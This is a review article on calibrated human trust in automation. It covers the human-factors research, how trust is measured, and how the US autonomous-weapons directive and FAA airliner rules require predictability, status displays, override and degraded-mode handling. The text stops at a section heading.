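# Calibrated trust in autonomous systems: predictability, status displays, override and degraded modes

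## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and dates from the 1980s, when pilots, ships' officers and plant operators were handing more and more of their manual work to computers. Their job became watching an autopilot or a process controller and repeatedly deciding whether to intervene. An operator who trusts the machine too much doesn't step in when it fails, while one who trusts it too little loses its help and may do worse by hand. In an aircraft or a missile battery, either mistake can kill people.

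### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to harm. The question of trust arises only when both conditions hold. Trustworthiness is how well the machine performs in given conditions, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as following the system's advice, leaving it engaged or not checking it. Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot can trust an autopilot and intend to engage it but not have time to do so.

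Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) gave the field the terms misuse, for relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, for rejecting it when it would help. In one case of misuse, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills in the 1980s, where some operators refused to work with automatic controllers at all, and the mills lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

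Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which even good detectors produce in large numbers when faults are rare. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real faults, sounds falsely in only 1% of healthy cases, and watches for a fault that occurs once in a thousand cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 faults, of which it catches 99, and there are 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who starts ignoring the alarm has correctly noticed that it is usually false, but ignoring it altogether may still be the wrong policy if the fault is deadly. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on the people left in charge. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse by operators, so misuse is not always the operator's fault.

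In 1987, Bonnie Muir proposed calibration as a remedy for too much or too little trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, credits her with the standard definition, in which the level of trust exactly matches the system's capabilities and actual performance. Trust above that level is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, while trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), Muir recommended making trustworthiness easier to perceive, giving users explicit criteria for judging it, helping them decide which functions to hand over, and correcting poorly calibrated trust.

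### What operators judge: performance, process and purpose

Operators must infer how trustworthy a system is from evidence that Lee and See sort into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does. For a system that warns a crew of high ground ahead, this means its record of how often it has warned in time and how often it has raised false alarms. Process is how it works. If it compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, a pilot who knows this also knows that it will fail if the position is wrong or the map has a gap. Purpose is why its designers built it, which was to stop crews from accidentally flying working aircraft into the ground. A crew that uses it to pick a route through mountains is using it for something it was not designed to do.

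A machine has no intentions, so "purpose" here means the designers' intentions, which help an operator only if someone has explained them. Lee and See report that operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust based on purpose, before they had seen how it performed.

People still seem to rely most on performance. Muir and Neville Moray ran two experiments with a simulated process plant and reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) that operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Relying on performance is reasonable, but a performance record covers only the conditions under which it was collected. Knowing how the automation works can warn an operator of a failure that hasn't happened yet. Lee and See add that trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis and to hold up better when it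 has several.

Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie, in *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), apply the scheme to aviation. They treat performance, process and purpose as parts of a mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to predict it, and propose that the more closely the operator's model matches the designer's, the better calibrated trust will be. They presented this as a research programme and had not yet tested it. The proposal also assumes that the designer's model is right, but designers can be wrong about how a machine will behave in service.

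### Why a correct average is not enough

Muir's definition doesn't specify what "the level of trust" should match. Most systems do some tasks well and others poorly, so a person's trust can match a system's average capability but be wrong for nearly every task. Lee and See therefore distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust varies with capability. An operator whose trust has poor resolution trusts the machine about as much at its worst as at its best. Lee and See use "specificity" to describe both whether trust applies to a particular function or mode instead of the whole system and whether it adjusts as conditions change.

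A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. An aid identifies objects on a sensor screen. It is right 95% of the time in clear conditions, which make up 80% of cases, and 60% of the time in clutter. The operator alone is right 80% of the time in either condition. An operator who always relies on the aid is right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of cases. One who relies on it only in clear conditions is right in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of cases.

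| How the operator uses the aid | Share of cases relied on | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 80% |
| Always | 100% | 88% |
| In a random 80% of cases | 80% | 86.4% |
| Only in clear conditions | 80% | 92% |

If the aid is right 88% of the time and an operator believes so, the operator is perfectly calibrated on average. But if they apply that figure to every case, they will follow the aid in clutter, where it is right 60% of the time and they would be right 80% of the time unaided. The operators in the last two rows rely on the aid equally often, but only one does so in the right places, so the frequency of reliance alone does not measure calibration.

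How well constant reliance works also depends on the mix of cases. Once fewer than about 57% of cases are clear, always following the aid is worse than never using it. If a unit moves to a place where only 20% of cases are clear, constant reliance on the same aid yields 67%, while the selective operator still gets 83%.

Selective reliance depends on the operator being able to tell clear cases from cluttered ones. An operator who recognises only half the cluttered cases, and relies on the aid in the other half, reaches 90% accuracy and loses half the gain. Accurate trust in the machine is not enough either, because the choice also depends on how accurate operators think their own judgment is. An operator may know that the aid is right 60% of the time in clutter but wrongly believe that unaided judgment there would be right only half the time. That operator will follow the aid and lose accuracy.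 In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) describe people as weighing the perceived trustworthiness of the machine against the perceived risk of doing without it, and an error in either perception can lead to the wrong choice.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking automation too rarely because it has seemed reliable. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to watch highly reliable automation while doing other tasks missed many of its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. Repeat experiments with experienced pilots and with rare faults gave the same result, so the effect isn't limited to novices or to unrealistically frequent faults. Lee and See also report that, in a flight simulation, doing the monitored task by hand for ten minutes substantially improved people's detection of later failures. It is harder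 to determine where complacency begins. Moray pointed out that checking takes time and attention, and that a person who checks a dial exactly as often as the odds and the stakes justify will still sometimes miss something. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency until someone has worked out how often the operator should have looked.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or overlook something the machine failed to flag, despite having contrary evidence at hand. Reliable systems seem to encourage this by making other sources of information look redundant. In one study that Lee and See cite, pilots also became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. The contrary evidence is essential to the definition. In the invented case above, the aid is wrong in one clear case out of twenty, and an operator who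 follows it in that case makes no error of judgment if they have no other information.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Since trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. The best-known questionnaire is that of Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), who collected words people associate with trust and distrust and reduced them to twelve statements, some about suspicion and some about confidence, which respondents rate from one to seven. In 2020, Wojton and colleagues published a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), whose nine statements cover how well users think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Other researchers have written questionnaires for particular users, such as soldiers who work with robots.

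These questionnaires are inexpensive and measure beliefs that observers cannot see. However, Wisniewski and colleagues warn that many of them mix items that express trust, such as agreeing that an algorithm helps one achieve one's goals, with items about things that may affect trust, such as agreeing that one understands what the algorithm should do. That understanding may increase trust, or reduce it if what one understands is discouraging, so a score that combines both kinds of item is hard to interpret.

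A trust score has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether 5.2 out of 7 is too much trust in an aid that is right 88% of the time. Beltrão and colleagues tried to give scores on one current instrument, the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a meaning by asking 938 people in two studies to also describe their trust in words, from "I trust it completely" downwards. They treat moderate-to-high answers as the desirable range and the very top answer as a possible sign of overtrust, which usefully corrects the habit of reading the highest score as the best result. But their respondents had only watched short videos about facial recognition and biometric payment, and the researchers based the desirable range on their general view of calibration, without measuring how well either system worked. Calibration depends on both trust and the system's performance, and a questionnaire measures only trust. Experimenters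 can work around the missing unit by varying the system's reliability and checking whether trust scores change with it.

Behavioural measures can record how long an operator leaves a controller engaged, how often they accept or overrule a recommendation, how often they look at the raw data, and whether they catch a planted failure. Work by Meyer, described by Lee and See, shows that it is useful to measure separately whether people act when an alarm sounds and whether they relax when it is silent, since a crew can be sceptical of every alarm and still take silence as proof that all is well.

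Self-reported and behavioral measures of trust often disagree. Lee and See cite work in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids more often. In another study, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure proneness to complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures when reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the questionnaire was meant to predict. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reports that after an AI adviser made errors, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust did. The review covers six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to the adviser's errors, so this finding is no more than suggestive.

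Some of the disagreement is expected from the definitions. Workload, the effort of engaging the system, shortage of time, fear of the consequences, and confidence in one's own skill all affect whether an attitude leads to action. An overloaded operator, for example, may rely on a system they distrust because they are too busy to do the task themselves. Wisniewski and colleagues add that the decision to rely is often yes or no, so a shift in attitude too small for a questionnaire to detect can change it. Studies also use the word "trust" for different things. Lee and See define it as an attitude, while the other most-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), makes it a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention.

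Behaviour is the better guide to safety because reliance is what causes accidents, but it must be counted carefully. The two operators in the table each rely on the aid in 80% of cases, so they would look identical in a log of overall use, though one makes 8 errors in a hundred and the other between 13 and 14. They can be told apart only by counting clear and cluttered cases separately, and finding out why the weaker operator makes more errors is likely to require a questionnaire or an interview.

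### Whether trust is the right target

Some researchers think designers should not aim for trust at all. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who work on teams of people and robots, start from interdependence, or who needs what from whom at each step of a task. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they and their colleagues ask that each party be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. Engineers can build and test all three abilities. On this approach, trust may follow when the working relationship is sound, but a team that tries to raise trust directly may end up improving the interface of a machine that nobody can direct.

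Benk and Sokol (2026) make a different complaint in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The aid was correct about the distance and trusting it was warranted, so by the usual test nothing went wrong. But the aid answered the wrong question, since the shortest path was not what the hiker most needed to know. Before consulting the aid, the hiker had considered waiting for the fog to clear or turning back, but the aid only compared the two paths.

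Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes a settled problem with known options and a right answer that can be checked. Decision theorists call this a small world. In a large world, the goals and possible outcomes are partly unknown, and there may be no fact about whether the advice was correct, which would leave nothing to calibrate trust against. They want AI tools to help people frame the decision and choose a strategy, as well as pick an option. Despite their title, they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they say outright that trust is not irrelevant.

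This objection applies to some tasks more than others. Calibration makes sense for questions that have a right answer, even if nobody knows it at the time, such as whether a radar track is a friendly aircraft or whether an autopilot is holding the selected speed. But whether to attack a target or abandon a landing depends on aims and alternatives that the machine may not represent, so an operator who is perfectly calibrated about the identification can still make a bad decision about the attack.

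Despite both objections, trust is still needed as an explanation. With the same display and the same means of taking over, one crew may intervene early while another waits, partly because they expect different things of the machine. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) keeps Lee and See's definition and treats trust as something that can mediate how much people rely on a technology. In one set of laboratory results that Lee and See report, a model of how trust changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance. Operators also cannot replace trust by checking everything. Chancey and colleagues describe a remote operator of many small drones who lacks trust in them and keeps going back to the raw data, which increases workload and worsens performance. Johnson and Bradshaw's properties support trust rather than replace it, because people come to trust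 a machine to the right degree by observing and predicting it. The objections are strong reasons not to treat a high trust score as a goal. Lee and See agree with the critics on this, and their first piece of advice to designers is to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust.

Designers can influence an operator's trust only indirectly, by changing the evidence it is based on. Predictable behaviour lets a trained person predict what the system will do. A status display shows what it is doing, what it will do next and how well it is working. A usable override lets the operator stop, correct or replace the system's action in the time available. A degraded mode, in which the system keeps running with reduced functions or protections after a fault or a loss of data, has to be visible because the operator's earlier level of trust is now too high. Realistic exercises let crews experience clutter,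 faults and time pressure before lives depend on how they respond.

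## Written requirements: the US weapons directive and aircraft certification rules

Written rules already require most of these features, though trust is seldom the stated reason. In the United States, a Pentagon directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets, and federal aviation rules cover the flight decks of airliners. Both set out what operators must be able to see and do, but the aviation rules are more precise.

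The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest public version, issued in 2023, replaced a 2012 directive of the same title. It classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous weapon is "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. One formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon that attacks any tank of that model is autonomous. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles.

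The directive allows autonomous weapons, but its central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the rule does not require manual control, and the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch, but one who decides everything before launch depends heavily on being able to predict what the weapon will do afterwards.

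### What the weapon must do and what the operator must see

Testing, training and doctrine must together give "sufficient confidence" in three things. The first is that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This is close to a requirement for predictability, but the clause does not specify who must be able to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and an engineer may foresee behaviour that surprises the crew. The training duties partly address this. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must keep training and doctrine good enough for operators and commanders to understand its limits, including under enemy action.

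The weapon must also complete each engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 text mentioned only time. A hypothetical munition might have permission to search a square five kilometres across for twenty minutes. If it finds nothing in that time, it must stop or obtain more input, and if the enemy has jammed the radio link, it must stop. The rule works only if the munition can detect that it has reached a limit, and a munition with a false satellite position may leave the square without detecting that it has done so.

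Finally, the weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Under the directive's 2012 wording, all these measures "will ensure" the results. The current wording, "sufficient confidence", is more realistic because no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it requires someone to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

For the operator's displays and controls, the Department of Defense sets three requirements:

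- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily. It might, for example, indicate clearly which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.
- The interface must give transparent feedback on system status.
- It must provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions.

The 2023 text replaced the 2012 requirement for "traceable" feedback with one for "transparent" feedback, and neither version defines its term. In ordinary usage, the change favours operators, because a log that lets investigators reconstruct a friendly-fire incident is traceable but doesn't help an operator who has eight seconds to act. The 2023 text covers investigators' needs in a separate clause, which requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit.

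The deactivation clause requires clear procedures but sets no time limit. A clear four-step shutdown that takes fifteen seconds could not stop a mistaken engagement that ends in ten. The definition of operator-supervised weapons gives a rough standard for those systems, because the operator must be able to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable.

### Failures, operating states and testing

The directive defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as designed. The causes it lists include software errors, jamming, decoys, lost communications, human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. A crew that misreads a working display can therefore be part of a system failure, and because the definition includes perceived degradation, it also covers a fault that the operator wrongly believes exists.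 Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the directive expressly says that this does not mean never firing.

An operating state is a variable or vector (a list of values) that reflects the status of the system. A state transition matrix characterises the system's ability to move from one operating state to another. A simple invented weapon with three states shows what the matrix records:

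| From | To search | To engage | To hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Automatic | Automatic or operator |
| Engage | Automatic | – | Automatic or operator |
| Hold fire | Operator only | Not possible | – |

An operator trained on this weapon knows that it cannot go straight from holding fire to engaging. If a software update makes that possible, the operator's prediction will be wrong, even though the three states and every label on the screen are unchanged. A test that checked each state separately could miss the problem.

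When software changes after a weapon's first operational test, the directive requires testers to identify any new operating states and check that critical safety features still work. New or revised states need additional testing, and changes to the transitions between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The work grows quickly with the number of states, because a system with *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions between different states, which is 6 for three states and 90 for ten.

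Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which arises when the system's parts interact. If a system uses AI, they must test whether the AI is robust and whether the services can rapidly reprogram it with new data. Rapid reprogramming lets engineers correct a fault in days, but each correction may leave operators with outdated knowledge of the system.

### Senior reviews, exemptions and the waiver

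Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at each of two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially.

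At the first review, officials verify that the design allows human judgment, keeps engagements within limits, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with plans for realistic testing. At the second, they check the test results, training, status feedback and deactivation procedures, and confirm that someone will monitor for changes in the environment, the data and the way units use the weapon. The checklist for the first review has no separate item for the operator's interface, so senior officials may not learn of a poor one until changing it is expensive.

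Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that target equipment in order to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
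- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Exempt weapons must still meet the testing and interface requirements, but the second exemption covers the situations in which an operator has the least time to notice and stop a mistake. The case for exempting these weapons is that they work under supervision, defend something specific, and do not target people. However, an object they misidentify may have a crew aboard.

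The first exemption depends on intended use as well as hardware. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military fields some weapons capable of autonomous operation as semi-autonomous purely because of policy. What operators can expect from these weapons therefore depends partly on a policy that could change without any change to the machine.

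The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing or interface requirements. The 2012 directive also excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exception, but a separate clause still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

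Outsiders have little evidence of how well the reviews work. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that, according to a spokesperson, no weapon had yet needed a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. People outside the department cannot tell whether a review has ever stopped a weapon because its operators could not understand it.

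### No threshold for trust, no mention of degraded modes

The directive sets no numerical threshold for trust or reliability. Instead it uses words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "acceptable". It requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and to oversee concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. The Pentagon's chief AI office has a similar task for the parts that do. A single number could hardly suit both a ship's missile defences and a small armed robot, so leaving the figures to each programme is defensible. But those figures would measure a weapon's trustworthiness, and no clause requires anyone to compare that with how trustworthy operators believe the weapon is. The Pentagon does separately fund a research centre, CaTE, to develop measures of trust.

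The directive also does not use the term "degraded mode", although the 2012 text came closer to addressing the issue. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets on their own if communications failed or deteriorated. An operator who lost the link could at least predict that much. The 2023 text has no such clause. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still excludes weapons that select their own targets, so one meant to do so after losing contact would count as autonomous and normally need senior review. The 2023 text therefore establishes who must approve this behaviour, but not what the operator should see when the link weakens or which functions should stop.

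Commentators disagreed more about the merits of the 2023 revision than about its effect. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

### Whether the directive is still in force

On June 5, 2026, the president issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No public report of a new text had appeared by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version is the latest one available to the public. It is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. By law, the department must notify the congressional defense committees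 of any change within 30 days.

The memorandum gives some indication of what a new version should contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which combines the functions of a status display and an override. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. This is useful in a weapon, but it may make trust harder to calibrate, because a system that keeps working smoothly outside those conditions may give the operator no sign that it has left them.

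Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision of the directive compressed testing or curtailed operators' judgment. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. However, the Pentagon had to reissue or cancel the 2012 version, or certify it as current, within five years, so the main change is the shorter interval. If the rules for retesting or deactivation change every year, training will have to change too.

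The Pentagon is also reorganising the offices that would apply the directive. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its mission would be to build uncrewed capabilities rapidly and cheaply, and its proposed powers are like those of a military service. The 2023 directive applies to every part of the department, but it makes the existing services, the special operations command and the defense agencies responsible for testing weapons and certifying operators. Combatant commands have the narrower duty of using weapons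 in line with their testing and training. If the new command buys its own weapons, a revised directive will need to make clear whether the command also takes on a service's testing and certification duties.

Changes to the test offices may matter more. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees tests with ordinary users in realistic conditions, issued a manual in December 2024 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the director's office to 46 people, about half its previous size. The 2012 directive required testing of every new operating state, but under the 2023 text such testing takes place "as directed by" that office. The services still have their own duty to test changes, but a smaller office has less capacity to notice that an update has altered a weapon's behaviour and insist on a new test.

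International rules are at an earlier stage. At a UN conference that ended on November 21, 2026, 128 states agreed to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. Opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement and left open whether the instrument will be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The expert group's 2025 working draft addressed predictability by excluding weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and control as the law of war requires. On human intervention, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like "appropriate" in the US directive, that phrase does not specify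 the time available to intervene or the means of doing so.

### Aircraft certification rules

Civil aviation rules are more detailed. In the United States, the rules for large transport aircraft are in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a manufacturer must show that a design complies before the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it. Three sections most directly address whether pilots can understand and control automation.

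Section 25.1302 covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. Equipment behaviour that matters to the operation of the aircraft must be predictable and unambiguous, and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Controls and information must be usable at the speed the task demands. The manufacturer must also, as far as practicable, give pilots the means to manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make in service. Regulators thus judge whether behaviour is predictable to a trained pilot, whereas the weapons directive leaves unclear to whom it must be predictable.

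Section 25.1322 ranks alerts by urgency. A warning needs an immediate response, a caution needs immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory may need a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for instance with a light and a sound. The design must also minimise false and nuisance alerts, which Parasuraman and Riley identified as the main cause of disuse.

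Section 25.1329 covers autopilots, automatic thrust and related guidance. The cockpit must show the current mode, any mode armed to take over next, and any transition or reversion between modes. The position of a selector switch is not an acceptable indication, because the automation may not be doing what the pilot selected. Each pilot must have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot without letting go of the control wheel, and pushing on the controls against the autopilot must not create a hazard. When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a warning they can see and hear.

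| Feature | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US rules for large aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable behaviour | Functions as anticipated against adaptive adversaries | Predictable and unambiguous for a trained crew |
| Status display | Transparent feedback on status | Current mode, armed modes, transitions and reversions |
| Override | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Quick disconnect within each pilot's reach; no hazard from overriding by force |
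| Loss of function | End the engagement or ask the operator if limits cannot be met | Visual and aural warning when the autopilot disconnects |

These aviation rules are also mostly qualitative. The FAA publishes guidance on acceptable ways to comply, and its best-known number is a limit on equipment failures, which says that a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No comparable figure exists for a pilot's understanding. Certification also depends on assumptions about how fast pilots will react, and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents called those assumptions into question. Airliners also have an advantage that rules can't give weapons, because normally nobody is trying to deceive an airliner's sensors.

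Machine learning makes predictability harder to demonstrate, because engineers train the system on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour. The European regulator, EASA, addressed this in a proposal opened for consultation in November 2025, with comments due by February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The approach builds on 2024 guidance centred on the "operational design domain", the set of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the AI. A developer defines the domain, monitors whether incoming data fall inside it, and gives users the information they need to respond when they do not. A pilot with such an indication could trust the system more inside the domain than outside it. But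 if the monitor misses an unfamiliar input, the pilot gets no warning and may trust the system too much.

### Turning a demand for trust into a testable requirement

If a programme office wrote "operators shall trust the system appropriately" into a contract, it could not tell whether the contractor had complied. In 2018 Patricia McDermott and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a guide to systems engineering for human-machine teams to address this problem. They sorted earlier research into ten themes, including observability, predictability, directing attention, directability (the user's ability to redirect the machine) and calibrated trust. Engineers using the guide interview the system's future users about their work and its difficult moments, with questions for each theme, then adapt the guide's general requirements to what they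 learn.

As an invented example, a gun turret tracks small drones by radar, identifies them with an infrared camera, and shoots them down. An interviewer might ask a gunner how they would know the camera had failed, what they would still believe about the objects on the screen, and what they would do next. The answers make the vague demand more specific. After losing the camera, the gunner should stop relying on the turret's identifications but continue to rely on its tracking. A requirement for that fault could read as follows, with all numbers illustrative.

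| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The infrared camera supplies no valid image for 0.5 seconds. |
| What the turret shows | Within 1 second of the trigger, it sounds a tone and displays "Camera lost. Identification off. Radar tracking on." The message stays until the fault ends. |
| What the turret stops doing | Within the same second, it stops identifying and selecting targets and ceases fire. It keeps tracking by radar and marks every track "unidentified". |
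| What the operator can do | Within 3 seconds of the message, cut power to the firing circuit with one switch. Alternatively, within 10 seconds, identify a target through a daylight camera and fire by hand. |
| Return to normal | When the camera recovers, automatic firing stays off until the operator turns it on again. |

Every row sets a requirement that a system can be tested against, and readers can see from the numbers trade-offs that the phrase "transparent feedback" hides. The slowest permitted route to manual fire takes 11.5 seconds from the last good image, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 575 metres in that time. If the gun reaches only 1,000 metres, the operator may get one chance to shoot or none. Shortening the delay before the alarm would save a fraction of a second, but the alarm would then sound at every brief flicker of the image, and crews might learn to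 ignore it.

The requirement also needs a pass mark, such as 95% of trained operators responding correctly in time. If 59 operators each face the fault once without warning and all succeed, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, because at a true rate of 95% the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Supporting a rate of 99% with the same confidence takes 299 operators without a failure. Fifty-nine trials shared among three gunners would be much weaker evidence, since they would soon learn to expect the fault.

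Timing the switch does not test trust, because a gunner who shuts everything down at the first tone would pass. Testers should also record whether operators keep using the radar tracks, and ask them afterwards which functions they thought were still working. A gunner who ignores good tracks after the camera fails distrusts the whole turret because of one faulty part, while one who still believes the old identifications has misunderstood the message. These errors need different remedies, so the test report should count them separately.

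## Experiments on how operators gain and lose trust

The gun turret requirement assumes that a gunner can stop trusting the camera but still trust the radar. Experiments on whether people do this began in the early 1990s, when John Lee and Neville Moray put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant.

### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurisation plant

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators ran a plant that heated a liquid to make it safe to drink. Three automatic controllers could run parts of the process, and the operator could do the job of any of them by hand. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control as transient and continuing faults occurred.

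A transient fault lowered trust most at first, and the effect then faded over several trials. According to Lee and See, it fades exponentially, so a fixed share of it remains from each trial to the next. If that share were 60%, a fault that lowered trust by 20 points would still lower it by 12 points one trial later, about 7 after two trials and about 4 after three. When a fault continued, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. The controller had not improved by then, which suggests that predictable faults reduce trust less than unpredictable ones.

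Trust did not recover fully when a faulty controller became reliable again. Lee and See suggest that this may be because an operator who has switched to manual control can no longer watch the automatic controller work, and so gets no evidence that it has improved. An aid that marks possible targets on a screen avoids this problem, because the operator can compare its marks with the picture without relying on them. A pump controller's display could provide similar evidence by showing what the controller would have done while the operator ran the pump by hand.

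A fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Operators in this plant could therefore make the distinction the turret's gunner has to make, although they had more time to think and were not under attack.

Operators tended to run the plant manually when they had high confidence in themselves and low trust in the controller, and automatically when the reverse was true. In his second experiment, Lee fitted a statistical model of each operator's behaviour from trial to trial, which accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results. These results are the source of the 60% to 86% that Lee and See report. The percentages do not show how much trust explains by itself, because the model also included self-confidence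 and a separate bias for each operator.

Operators were also much more willing to give up automatic control than manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults disabled the automatic controllers. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic control, and the rest continued manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Misplaced self-confidence may be part of the reason. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, the experimenters modelled the automation on the participants' behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but participants still had more confidence in themselves. Drivers lost more trust in an imperfect navigation aid after it made errors in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

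### Missing failures when reliability never changes

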